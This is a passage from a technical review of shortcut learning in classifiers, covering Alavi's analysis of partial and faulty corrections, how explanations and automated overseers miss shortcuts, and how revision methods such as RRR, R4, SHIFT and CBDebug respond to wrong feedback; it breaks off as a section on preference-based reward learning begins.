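Alavi shows with a simple linear model that a missed shortcut can do more harm after a correction even if the model gives it the same weight as before.

The model has two equally common classes, one relevant feature and any number of shortcuts. Each feature points to the right class with a fixed probability, and given the class, the features are independent. With unlimited data, logistic regression then gives each feature an influence equal to its log-odds, which Alavi calls its salience:

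salience = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the feature points to the right class.

Suppose the relevant feature is right 80% of the time, one shortcut is right 90% of the time, and another is right 85% of the time. Their saliences are ln 4 = 1.386, ln 9 = 2.197 and ln 5.67 = 1.735.

Covering a shortcut means training the model on edited copies in which the shortcut's value is random, such as copies that give each bird a random background. The shortcut then matches the label half the time, so its salience is ln 1 = 0 and the model does not use it. The other saliences do not change.

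A group's margin is the salience of the relevant feature, plus the salience of every uncovered shortcut that points to the right class, minus the salience of every uncovered shortcut that points to the wrong one. The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is positive. The table applies this rule to the example, for inputs on which the relevant feature is right.

| Shortcuts covered | Neither misleads | Only the first misleads | Only the second misleads | Both mislead |
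|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 0.92 | 1.85 | −2.55 |
| First | 3.12 | 3.12 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Second | 3.58 | −0.81 | 3.58 | −0.81 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the group where only the second shortcut misleads, the margin with nothing covered is 1.386 + 2.197 − 1.735 = 1.85, so the model gets the group right. Covering the first shortcut lowers the margin to 1.386 − 1.735 = −0.35, and the model gets the group wrong, because the second shortcut keeps its weight and the first no longer counteracts it. In general, covering a shortcut that points the right way makes the model wrong on a group if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience.

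In this model, worst-group accuracy cannot fall as coverage grows. The worst group is always the one where every uncovered shortcut misleads, so its margin is the relevant feature's salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms. In the example, covering the first shortcut raises the lowest margin from −2.55 to −0.35, but the model still misclassifies the group.

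A partial correction can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without helping any input in the worst group. The uncorrected model in the example in effect takes a majority vote of the three features. With the first shortcut covered, the model always follows the second, because the second shortcut's weight (1.735) is greater than the relevant feature's (1.386). Suppose that neither shortcut has any connection to the right class when the model is in use. Across all inputs, including those on which the relevant feature is wrong, the uncorrected model would be right 65% of the time, the partly corrected model 50%, and a model with both shortcuts covered 80%.

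Overseers do not always need to find every shortcut, because the model classifies every group correctly once the relevant feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. If the second shortcut were right only 75% of the time, its salience would be 1.099, and covering the first would be enough. Covering the strongest shortcuts first is most efficient.

These results assume that developers edit every training example. If they edit only half, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time still matches it 70% of the time, so the model still gives it some weight. In Alavi's simulations, when every example was edited, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred, but when half were edited, only about 35% did. Editing half the examples is a poor remedy, though, because the model keeps using the covered shortcuts.

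Covering some shortcuts can also increase the weight of a missed one relative to the other features. This happens in a second version of the model, in which the relevant feature and the uncovered shortcuts always match the training labels. In one simulation with three shortcuts, covering the first raised the second's weight from 0.467 to 0.548, with the overall size of the weights held constant.

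### How the two errors combine

A missed shortcut also makes a model more vulnerable to mistakes about the relevant feature. Suppose a program replaces the backgrounds of bird photographs but occasionally also replaces a waterbird with a landbird, without changing the label from "waterbird". If the automatic check accepts such an edit, Alavi calls it a false accept.

If a share δ of the edited examples are bad in this way, a relevant feature that used to match the label with probability p now matches it with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. When half the edits are bad, this probability is 50% for any p, so the model learns to ignore the feature, just as if an overseer had forbidden it. A smaller share of bad edits has the same effect, but weaker.

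Suppose a relevant feature is right 90% of the time and two shortcuts are right 95% and 80% of the time. If the developer covers only the stronger shortcut, the relevant feature still has to match the label more often than the 80% one. With 12.5% bad edits, it matches the label 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of the time, which is no better than the missed shortcut, so the tolerance for bad edits is 12.5%. Covering both shortcuts raises the tolerance to 50%, because the relevant feature then only has to do better than chance.

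In general, the tolerance is (p − q) / (2p − 1), where q is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, converted back into a probability.

| Shortcuts covered | q | Share of bad edits the model can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.7% | None |
| Only the weaker | 95% | None |
| Only the stronger | 80% | Just under 12.5% |
| Both | 50% | Just under 50% |

Where the table gives no tolerance, the model fails on its worst group even if every edit is good. Unequal class sizes reduce the tolerance further, because the model also favours the more common class.

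Noiseless data are even more fragile. Suppose the relevant feature and a missed shortcut both match the label in every original training example. A single bad edit then adds a landbird labelled "waterbird", with the missed shortcut still indicating "waterbird". Now only the missed shortcut matches the label in every example, because the bird itself doesn't match in the edited one. Alavi proves, for data that also include a good edit with the opposite values of the covered shortcuts, that all the weight ends up on missed shortcuts if training continues until the model fits every example as decisively as possible.

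In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the model tolerated up to 5 bad edits under a moderate penalty and up to 30 under a stronger one. The result also depends on the missed shortcut always predicting the correct label in training. One genuine example in which it predicted the wrong label would restore some weight to the relevant feature.

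Alavi tested these ideas on real photographs with a version of Waterbirds that has two shortcuts. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark matched it 90% of the time. The results are averages over five runs of a network already trained on ImageNet.

| Shortcuts covered | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
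|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other shortcut was misleading, but by much less than in UrbanCars. The birds themselves gave the network strong evidence, so losing one helpful shortcut seldom changed its prediction.

Bad edits did far more damage. When Alavi covered only the background and made 5% of the edits bad, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the uncorrected network's 66.5%. Correctly identifying the background as a shortcut was therefore no better than leaving the network alone when the watermark was missed and a few edits were bad. In another test, Alavi swapped the bird in each image and kept everything else the same. The share of these images that the network classified by the bird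 fell from 90% to 18%. The network tolerated more bad edits when Alavi covered both shortcuts.

### Where deep networks departed from the theory

A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the animal 95% of the time. An uncorrected network correctly classified 99.2% of images like those in the training set but none in its worst group. Alavi trained networks with all 16 possible combinations of covered shortcuts.

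| Number of shortcuts covered | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

Getting three of the four verdicts right achieved almost nothing here, because the animal's shape was a weaker signal than any one of the shortcuts. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where a newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right answer and an uncovered one pointed to the wrong answer. Across all groups, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the direction the theory predicts.

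The theory predicted that covering another shortcut would make no difference to groups in which every misleading shortcut was already covered, but those groups lost an average of 8.5 points. The losses were largest, at 24.5 points, when the last shortcut was covered. The remaining shortcuts had led the network to the right answer on images where the animal was hard to identify. The table of margins leaves out such inputs because it assumes that the relevant feature is right.

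Bad edits also reduced accuracy gradually, whereas the linear model predicts a sharp failure once they exceed the tolerance. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% were bad. Training until the network fitted every example was clearly more sensitive to bad edits than regularised training only when three particular shortcuts were covered. In that case, 2% bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 27.4% to 15.5%, compared with a fall from 20.5% to 17.1% under regularised training.

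The theory's first predictions for the bird photographs were too high, at a tolerance of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Adjusting for the fact that only 21% of the birds were waterbirds lowered the predictions to 3% and 21%, which fit the results. Alavi derived this adjustment after seeing the first predictions fail, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

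Editing only half the images worked less well in these networks than expected from the simulations alone. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs was 40.3% when half the images were edited, compared with 70.9% when all of them were.

The network with four shortcuts also shows that a correction can increase reliance on a missed shortcut. In one of five runs, the uncorrected network hardly used the grating. Randomising it changed the output by 0.08 on average, less than harmless edits did. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts, the change was 2.97, more than ten times the effect of the harmless edits. An overseer who tested the grating before the correction would have had good reason to leave it out.

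Teaching a network to ignore some shortcuts did not teach it to ignore others. When Alavi added four more shortcuts but trained the network to ignore only the original four, accuracy on images where only the new shortcuts were misleading fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy on images like the training set stayed above 99%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

### Why overseers miss shortcuts

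Explanations are much better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at revealing an unsuspected one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tested a model only if adding the shortcut to images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that shortcut.

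They evaluated three kinds of explanation: heatmaps; concept tests, which measure how much the output depends on a concept chosen by the user; and influence rankings, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. Someone who knew what to look for could find the tag and the stripes with heatmaps and concept tests, but these methods worked less well for the blur. Heatmaps can't show a shortcut that is missing from the images being inspected, and concept tests only find shortcuts that the user thinks to test for.

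Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. Telling such a model to ignore the tag would do little harm, since the tag is irrelevant. But it would waste effort and could give the overseer false confidence that the model's main shortcut had been dealt with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

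| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept tests tended to reject the model. Without a warning, explanations may have raised some doubts, but they lowered the median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The influence rankings did not help participants tell good models from bad ones, because those who saw them also gave normal models a median of 3. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) argue more optimistically in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts.

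AI overseers can also miss a shortcut because the evidence they receive doesn't represent it. Alavi built an automated overseer that compares a model's difficult cases with its most confident successes and proposes how they differ. On the bird photographs, it found both the background and the watermark. It did worse with a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two known shortcuts in that task are words shared by the two sentences and negation words such as "no".

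The automated overseer never proposed the words shared by the two sentences as a feature, although it was given lists of words from individual sentences and samples of sentence pairs. It also had evidence about negation. In one run, "no" appeared in 46% of the sentences that the classifier confidently and correctly judged to be contradictions, and in 4% of the difficult ones. The language model summarising these differences mostly described them as differences in style. In another run, negation remained among the proposed features, but the overseer classed it as part of the sentence's legitimate content. The language models were small Qwen2.5 models, so current models might do better with the same evidence.

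Shortcuts can also hide one another. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the uncorrected network's predictions, because the other seven still pointed to the same answer. A test that looked for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the network's output score, which can shift even when the prediction stays the same, found all eight within two or three rounds of correction.

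Some shortcuts become noticeable only after a stronger one has been corrected. In one run on the bird photographs, Alavi's automated overseer found the watermark only after the network had learned to ignore the background. Similarly, Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners in skin-lesion images when they inspected a model corrected for coloured patches. The problem did not show in test accuracy, which was 88.4% before the correction and 88.1% after, while the share of the heatmap that fell on the patch dropped from 33.2% to 16.6%.

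The model may have relied on the corners before it was corrected. The published example can't rule this out, because it shows heatmaps of two corrected models for a single image and none of the original model. Friedrich and colleagues also found that different heatmap methods sometimes contradicted each other. Whether or not the correction caused the reliance, the overseers found it only because they inspected the model again afterward.

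## How revision methods respond to wrong corrections

The harm from a wrong correction depends partly on the revision method that applies it. One method may remove a relevant feature almost completely, while another has little effect. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers usually test these methods with correct instructions. Friedrich and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier work had used only correct instructions.

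### Penalties on explanations

Many methods for image classifiers build on Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017. An overseer masks the pixels that the model should ignore, and training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (m × g)²

Here m is 1 for a forbidden pixel and 0 for any other. The gradient g measures how much the model's output (the sum of the logarithms of its class probabilities) changes when the pixel changes slightly. The sum runs over every pixel of every training image, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The full version also penalises large model weights. The formula treats a forbidden pixel the same way whether it belongs to a source tag or to the horse.

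In the two-feature example, y = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.6 in training. A mask that wrongly forbids x₁ adds a penalty of λw₁², because the gradient for a feature in a linear model is its weight. The best weights are then w₁ = 0.64 / (0.64 + λ) and w₂ = 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − w₁).

| λ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Squared error if the features are unrelated in use |
|---|---|---|---|
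| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 5.76 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| x₁ deleted | 0 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

A mild penalty therefore does limited harm even if the mask is wrong, and a very strong one is almost the same as deleting the feature. Developers can also protect themselves by choosing λ with test data in which the shortcut no longer works. When the mask is wrong, as it is here, a λ of zero would perform best on such data. Friedrich and colleagues chose λ this way, from values between 0.01 and 1,000,000, but they point out that real projects may have no such data.

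A deep network can also reduce the penalty without giving up the feature. In the skin-lesion photographs, a model that relies on the coloured patches should do better when harmless lesions have a patch beside them. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on a test set with these patches and 88.4% on one without them. After training with the penalty, the scores were 94.2% and 88.1%, so the gap grew slightly even though the heatmaps had shifted away from the patches. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the models still used the patches to some extent. A penalty that only partly enforces a correct instruction may also only partly enforce a wrong one.

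### Six methods with faulty masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods on the digits and on clothing pictures, both with grey squares. Uncorrected networks scored 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing. RRR is the penalty described above, and RRR-G and RBR are variants that measure a pixel's importance differently. CDEP penalises the calculated contribution of a whole region. HINT rewards the network for relying on a region that the overseer marks as relevant, and CE adds copies of the training images with the masked region randomised. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

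| Method | Digits: arbitrary mask | Digits: incomplete mask | Digits: correct mask | Clothing: arbitrary mask | Clothing: incomplete mask | Clothing: correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
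| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

The arbitrary masks touched neither the object nor the square, so they should have made no difference. For RRR, HINT and CE, the changes were smaller than the variation between runs. Because the masks didn't touch the object, even the large losses in the table don't show what happens when an overseer forbids a relevant feature.

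RBR lost 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing. The standard deviations were 39.6 and 24.5 points, so some networks probably collapsed while others were much less affected. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect that training collapsed into random guessing. RBR could be unstable with correct masks too. When the researchers applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, accuracy did not recover. The losses may therefore come more from unstable training than from the content of the mask.

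CDEP, by contrast, gained 18 and 12 points from masks that contained no useful information. On the digits, this was almost as much as it gained from correct masks, which suggests it was not using the feedback. With empty masks it gained only 3.5 and 6.0 points, which was within the variation between runs, so penalising some region seems to help even if it is the wrong one. A developer who saw accuracy rise could easily conclude that the mask was right.

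On the digits, all six methods except RRR-G and CE did nearly as well with incomplete masks as with correct ones. CE did worse because its edited copies still contain half of the square, and the shade of that half reveals the digit. On the clothing, RRR and RBR also did clearly worse with incomplete masks than with correct ones. HINT did much better with half of the garment marked than with all of it, which is hard to explain by mask quality.

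RRR needed only a few dozen correct masks to overcome the shortcut, while CE needed considerably more. A few dozen wrong masks might also be enough to mislead RRR, although the experiment did not test this.

### Stricter penalties

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that the original penalty is too easy to satisfy because it measures the gradient only at the training images. In a complex network, the gradient for a masked pixel can be small at a training image but large after a tiny change to that image. Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient as the masked pixels vary within a set range. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so different versions of R4 use random samples, a directed search or a mathematical upper bound.

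The version with the upper bound raised worst-group accuracy on the digits to 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for the original penalty and 22.4% for ordinary training. On skin-lesion photographs the figures, in the same order, were 71.5%, 63.0% and 51.7%. If the bound is small enough, it guarantees that the prediction won't change when the masked pixels vary within the range. The guarantee is just as strong when the mask wrongly covers a relevant feature. The network then becomes insensitive to that feature, so a method that enforces corrections better may also make wrong ones more harmful.

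Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 with four kinds of faulty mask. Enlarged masks reduced worst-group accuracy the most, because they also suppressed part of the object. Masks that were shifted slightly or put in the wrong place also reduced it, especially on a dataset with large masks, while shrunken masks had little effect. The test with enlarged masks comes closer than Friedrich and colleagues' experiment to testing what happens when an overseer forbids relevant features, but an enlarged mask still covers the whole shortcut, so it combines a correct instruction with a wrong one. With R4, an overseer who is unsure where a shortcut ends would do better to draw the mask too small than too large, but the results for CE show that this isn't true of every method.

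Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the number of masks while leaving the general penalty on large weights unchanged. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used the penalty. They suggest that in many earlier methods the penalty may matter more for robustness than the masks do. Such a method, like CDEP, could appear to work even with wrong masks.

### Added counterexamples

Developers can also add training examples that contradict the shortcut, as Alavi did with edited copies. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) generate edits aimed at a model's current weaknesses. A program alters an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two versions to decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has, the altered image gets the new label;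 otherwise it keeps the old one. The developer adds these images to the training data and retrains the classifier.

The teacher's job can be hard, as it is with one of their datasets, which has 1,507 images of follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, from rat ovaries. The classifier must tell resting follicles from growing ones. The correct answer depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images. The method raised accuracy, averaged equally over the four combinations of size and stage, from 65.9% to 83.9%. A teacher who thought size defined the stage would have wrongly relabeled images in which only the size had changed.

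Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on simpler images, in which a square's brightness determined the class and the background's brightness was a shortcut. The first was a model trained on data without the shortcut, which they call an oracle. The others were a human, a program that knew which pixels were relevant, and a random teacher that accepted or rejected each edit with equal probability. After one round, the first three had improved the classifier, the oracle most, while the random teacher had reduced its accuracy to chance.

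Extra images alone did not help, so the improvement came from the teachers' judgments. A teacher's mistakes become wrong labels in the training data. Giving an image the new label when only the background has changed reinforces the shortcut. If the square has changed but the image keeps the old label, the classifier learns to ignore the relevant feature. The random teacher made each mistake about half the time, far more often than a reasonable overseer would. A teacher who consistently believes that the background matters is a more realistic risk, but this comparison did not include one.

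A teacher that wrongly treats the background as relevant could also make the resulting classifier look good. Bender and colleagues choose which version of the classifier to keep by generating edits of held-out images and counting how many the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the classifier also treated the background as relevant, the teacher would accept the edits and the score would be high.

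### Switching off internal features

Some methods let overseers disable parts of a trained network. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this with small text classifiers that each had 30 internal features. A word cloud showed the phrases that activated each feature most, and ten crowd workers said which class the phrases suggested. In most of the experiments, the researchers switched off a feature if the majority's answer did not match the class it supported in the network. They then retrained the last layer on the original data.

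Their first experiment in effect included a deliberate test of wrong corrections. They ranked the features by the workers' ratings and switched off different thirds, including the highest-rated third. The table gives F1 scores on restaurant reviews, which the network classified as positive or negative, and on product reviews, which it sorted into four categories.

| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
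|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Lowest-rated third | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Middle third | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Highest-rated third | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Highest-rated and middle thirds | 0.599 | 0.556 |

The workers' ratings were informative, because switching off the features they rated highest reduced performance the most. Retraining the last layer did not make up for the loss. The loss was much smaller in a second type of network, where switching off the highest-rated third of features lowered F1 on restaurant reviews only from 0.799 to 0.798. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that these features duplicated one another and that the word clouds described them poorly. When features overlap this much, an overseer can wrongly forbid one without visibly reducing accuracy.

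In another experiment, the workers' choices made a bias worse. The network was meant to recognise abusive messages but tended to treat messages about women as abusive. The researchers told the workers not to use gendered words as evidence for either class, and the workers' answers led to the removal of 12 of the 30 features on average. A measure of how much false positives depended on gender then rose from 0.232 to 0.303 (0 means no difference). Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both gendered and abusive, such as "these girls are terrible". When one annotator instead removed every feature involving gendered words, the measure fell to 0.205, but F1 dropped from 0.783 to 0.743. A single feature can combine a shortcut with relevant information, so an overseer who can only keep it or switch it off must either leave the shortcut in or lose the relevant information.

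*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a newer method that breaks a network's activity into narrower features. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. SHIFT finds the features that most affect a classifier's answers and shows a person the text that activates each one. The person decides which features are irrelevant to the task, and the developer sets those to zero.

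SHIFT was tested on a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. A human judged 55 of the 67 features that affected the classifier's answers to be irrelevant. The table shows accuracy on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
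| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off by human judgment | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 features with the most effect on gender predictions switched off | 88.5% | 62.9% |

The choice of features matters, as the second and fourth rows show. Both lists contained 55 features and gave the same accuracy for profession, but their worst-group accuracy differed by 13 points. Marks and colleagues warn that switching off features may also disrupt the intended signal, and retraining can restore some of the lost accuracy. Here, retraining did so without bringing the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data. Retraining may not help if the overseer has forbidden a relevant feature, because the classifier still has to work without it. Only 12 features were left in this case, so a few more wrong rejections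 could have substantially reduced accuracy.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human in SHIFT with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession, from 0 to 4, and the researchers switched off influential features that it rated as unrelated to profession. The model often gave related features a 0, a mistake that can cause a relevant feature to be switched off. To reduce this risk, the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. After they adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, the model's agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, though newer models may do better.

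Karvonen and colleagues used SHIFT to compare autoencoders. The autoencoders' scores with and without the language model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.81, so the verdicts made little difference to which autoencoders scored higher. This doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because the comparison could give the same result even if the language model misjudged many individual features.

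### Reweighting by subgroup labels

Other methods leave the network's features alone and change how much each training example counts. A developer can discard examples from large groups until all the groups are the same size, or give examples from small groups more weight. Both approaches require group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when some of those labels are wrong.

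Suppose a dataset has 10,000 bird photographs: 4,800 waterbirds on water, 4,800 landbirds on land and 200 (2%) of each mismatched combination. Annotators get the background wrong 5% of the time, at random. They correctly label 190 of the 200 waterbirds on land, but they also label 240 of the 4,800 waterbirds on water as "land". The group labelled "waterbird, land" then has 430 photographs, and only 44% of them show waterbirds on land.

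Balancing gives this labelled group a quarter of the total weight, but most of that weight goes to ordinary pictures of waterbirds on water. The true waterbirds on land get 11.1% instead of 25%. In general, if p is the share of wrong background labels and π is the true share of each mismatched group, the labelled group's share is q = (1 − p)π + p(½ − π). The true group's share after balancing is

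(1 − p)π / 4q + pπ / 4(½ − q)

| Wrong background labels | Share after balancing, if the true share is 2% | Share after balancing, if the true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 20.1% | 24.1% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

When half the subgroup labels are wrong, balancing has no effect and the groups keep their original shares. Stromberg and colleagues prove that as the error rate rises to that point, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly to that of an uncorrected model, and never below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common classes, random errors, and groups that have the same spread and differ only in their averages. Small groups are the most vulnerable to labeling errors, and they are usually the reason for the correction. Stromberg and colleagues cite research that found error rates of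 up to 40% in human image labels, and they expect subgroup labels to be similarly noisy.

The proof doesn't cover an overseer who groups the data by the wrong attribute. If someone grouped the bird pictures by beak shape, balancing would make beak shape useless for predicting the type of bird. Perfect labels would then do the most damage, because noise in the labels would weaken the correction.

As a remedy, Stromberg and colleagues propose RAD-UW, a method that needs no subgroup labels in training. It first trains a simple classifier with a penalty on its weights so strong that it should keep only the most obvious features, which the researchers expect to be shortcuts. It treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority, then trains a second classifier on all the data with extra weight on those examples. On several public datasets, RAD-UW did better than methods that relied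 on subgroup labels, even when only 5% of those labels were wrong.

RAD-UW replaces the overseer's labels with the assumption that the most obvious features are shortcuts. If the most obvious feature is relevant, the method gives extra weight to examples in which that feature is misleading. Lin and colleagues proved that the training data alone can't always show whether a feature is relevant or a shortcut. Researchers still need a small set of correctly labelled examples to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty.

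### Models that predict through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models predict a class only through named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest". Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, asked six users to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. They then compared only removing those concepts, removing them and retraining in the ordinary way, and using their own method, CBDebug. In a separate test, a language model marked the concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy for PIP-Net models, which learned roughly 100 to 200 concepts, and Post-hoc CBM models, which had about 10 to 30.

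| Dataset, model and overseer | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, PIP-Net, users | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM, users | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM, language model | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| CelebA, Post-hoc CBM, language model | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

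Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but lowered Post-hoc CBM's performance on the worst group. Enouen and Galhotra report that the feedback matched the known shortcuts, so this decline doesn't mean the overseers were wrong. They suspect that Post-hoc CBM had so few concepts, and depended so heavily on the shortcut, that it made little use of the relevant ones. After ordinary retraining, the model replaced the removed concepts with other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

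CBDebug uses the marked concepts to reweight the training images. It pairs each image's concept scores with its class label, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a pair came from the shuffled set, and the image gets a weight of η / (1 − η). This breaks the link between the marked concepts and the label. CBDebug also blends images of the marked concepts into some training images.

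A wrong mark can therefore do more harm than removing the concept. Suppose users mark a relevant concept that is present in 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, and the two classes are equally common. Images that follow the pattern get a weight of about 0.56, while the exceptions get a weight of 5. In the reweighted data, the concept is present in half of each class, so it no longer predicts the label. Training then discourages the model from using the concept and weakens other relevant features that occur with it.

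Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate or adversarial feedback can undermine the gains from CBDebug. On Waterbirds with Post-hoc CBM, the standard deviation across the six user sessions was 16.2 points, so the language model's higher average is weak evidence that its marks were better. CBDebug accepts only one verdict on each concept for the whole task, so it can't handle a concept that is a shortcut for one class and relevant for another.

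When a model gets a concept's value wrong in an individual case, an expert can correct it, for example by marking a missed lesion as present. But the correction changes the prediction only if the model gives that concept enough weight.

Suppose a concept matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, and the final layer learns from annotators' recorded values for that concept. If those values are accurate, the concept's influence in log-odds is ln 9, or 2.20. If annotators recorded a random 20% of the values wrongly, the recorded concept matches the diagnosis 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and its influence falls to 1.05.

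Suppose a patient's other concepts contribute −1.5 to the total, and a doctor correctly marks the lesion as present. The model trained on accurate values then gives a total of 0.70, or a 67% chance of disease. The model trained on noisy values gives −0.45, or 39%, and still makes the wrong diagnosis. Errors in the training values can therefore limit how much an expert's later corrections help.

### How visible and reversible the failures are

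The methods also differ in how easily a developer can notice and undo a mistake. The last two columns of the table below are inferred from how the methods work, not measured.

| Method | Typical failure | Visibility of the failure | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on explanations | A mask over the object suppresses relevant features, or the penalty improves accuracy whatever the mask | Low if the developer checks with the same kind of heatmap that training penalised | Moderate: retrain without the mask, or return to a saved model |
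| Added counterexamples | The teacher's mistakes become wrong labels | High if errors are random and frequent, low if the teacher is consistently wrong and also judges the result | Moderate: delete the mislabelled images and retrain |
| Switching off internal features | The network loses relevant information, or keeps a feature that mixes it with a shortcut | High if the feature was important, low if other features duplicate it | Easy before retraining: switch the feature back on |
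| Reweighting by subgroup | Noisy labels weaken the correction, and a wrong choice of groups suppresses a relevant feature | Low if the same noisy labels define the test groups | Fairly easy if only the last layer was retrained |
| Removing named concepts | Too few useful concepts remain, or retraining brings in other shortcuts | High for lost accuracy, and fairly high for new shortcuts because the concepts have names | Easy after removal alone, harder after CBDebug has retrained the model |
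| Training on recorded concept values | Wrong values weaken the concept's influence | Moderate: an expert's correct changes have too little effect on predictions | Hard: someone must correct the records before retraining |

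## When the feedback is preferences between answers

Many language models learn partly from people's comparisons of answers. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. A developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators judge features implicitly when they tend to pick longer or more flattering answers, and developers judge them explicitly when they declare such a feature a bias and remove it.

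### From comparisons to a trained model

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

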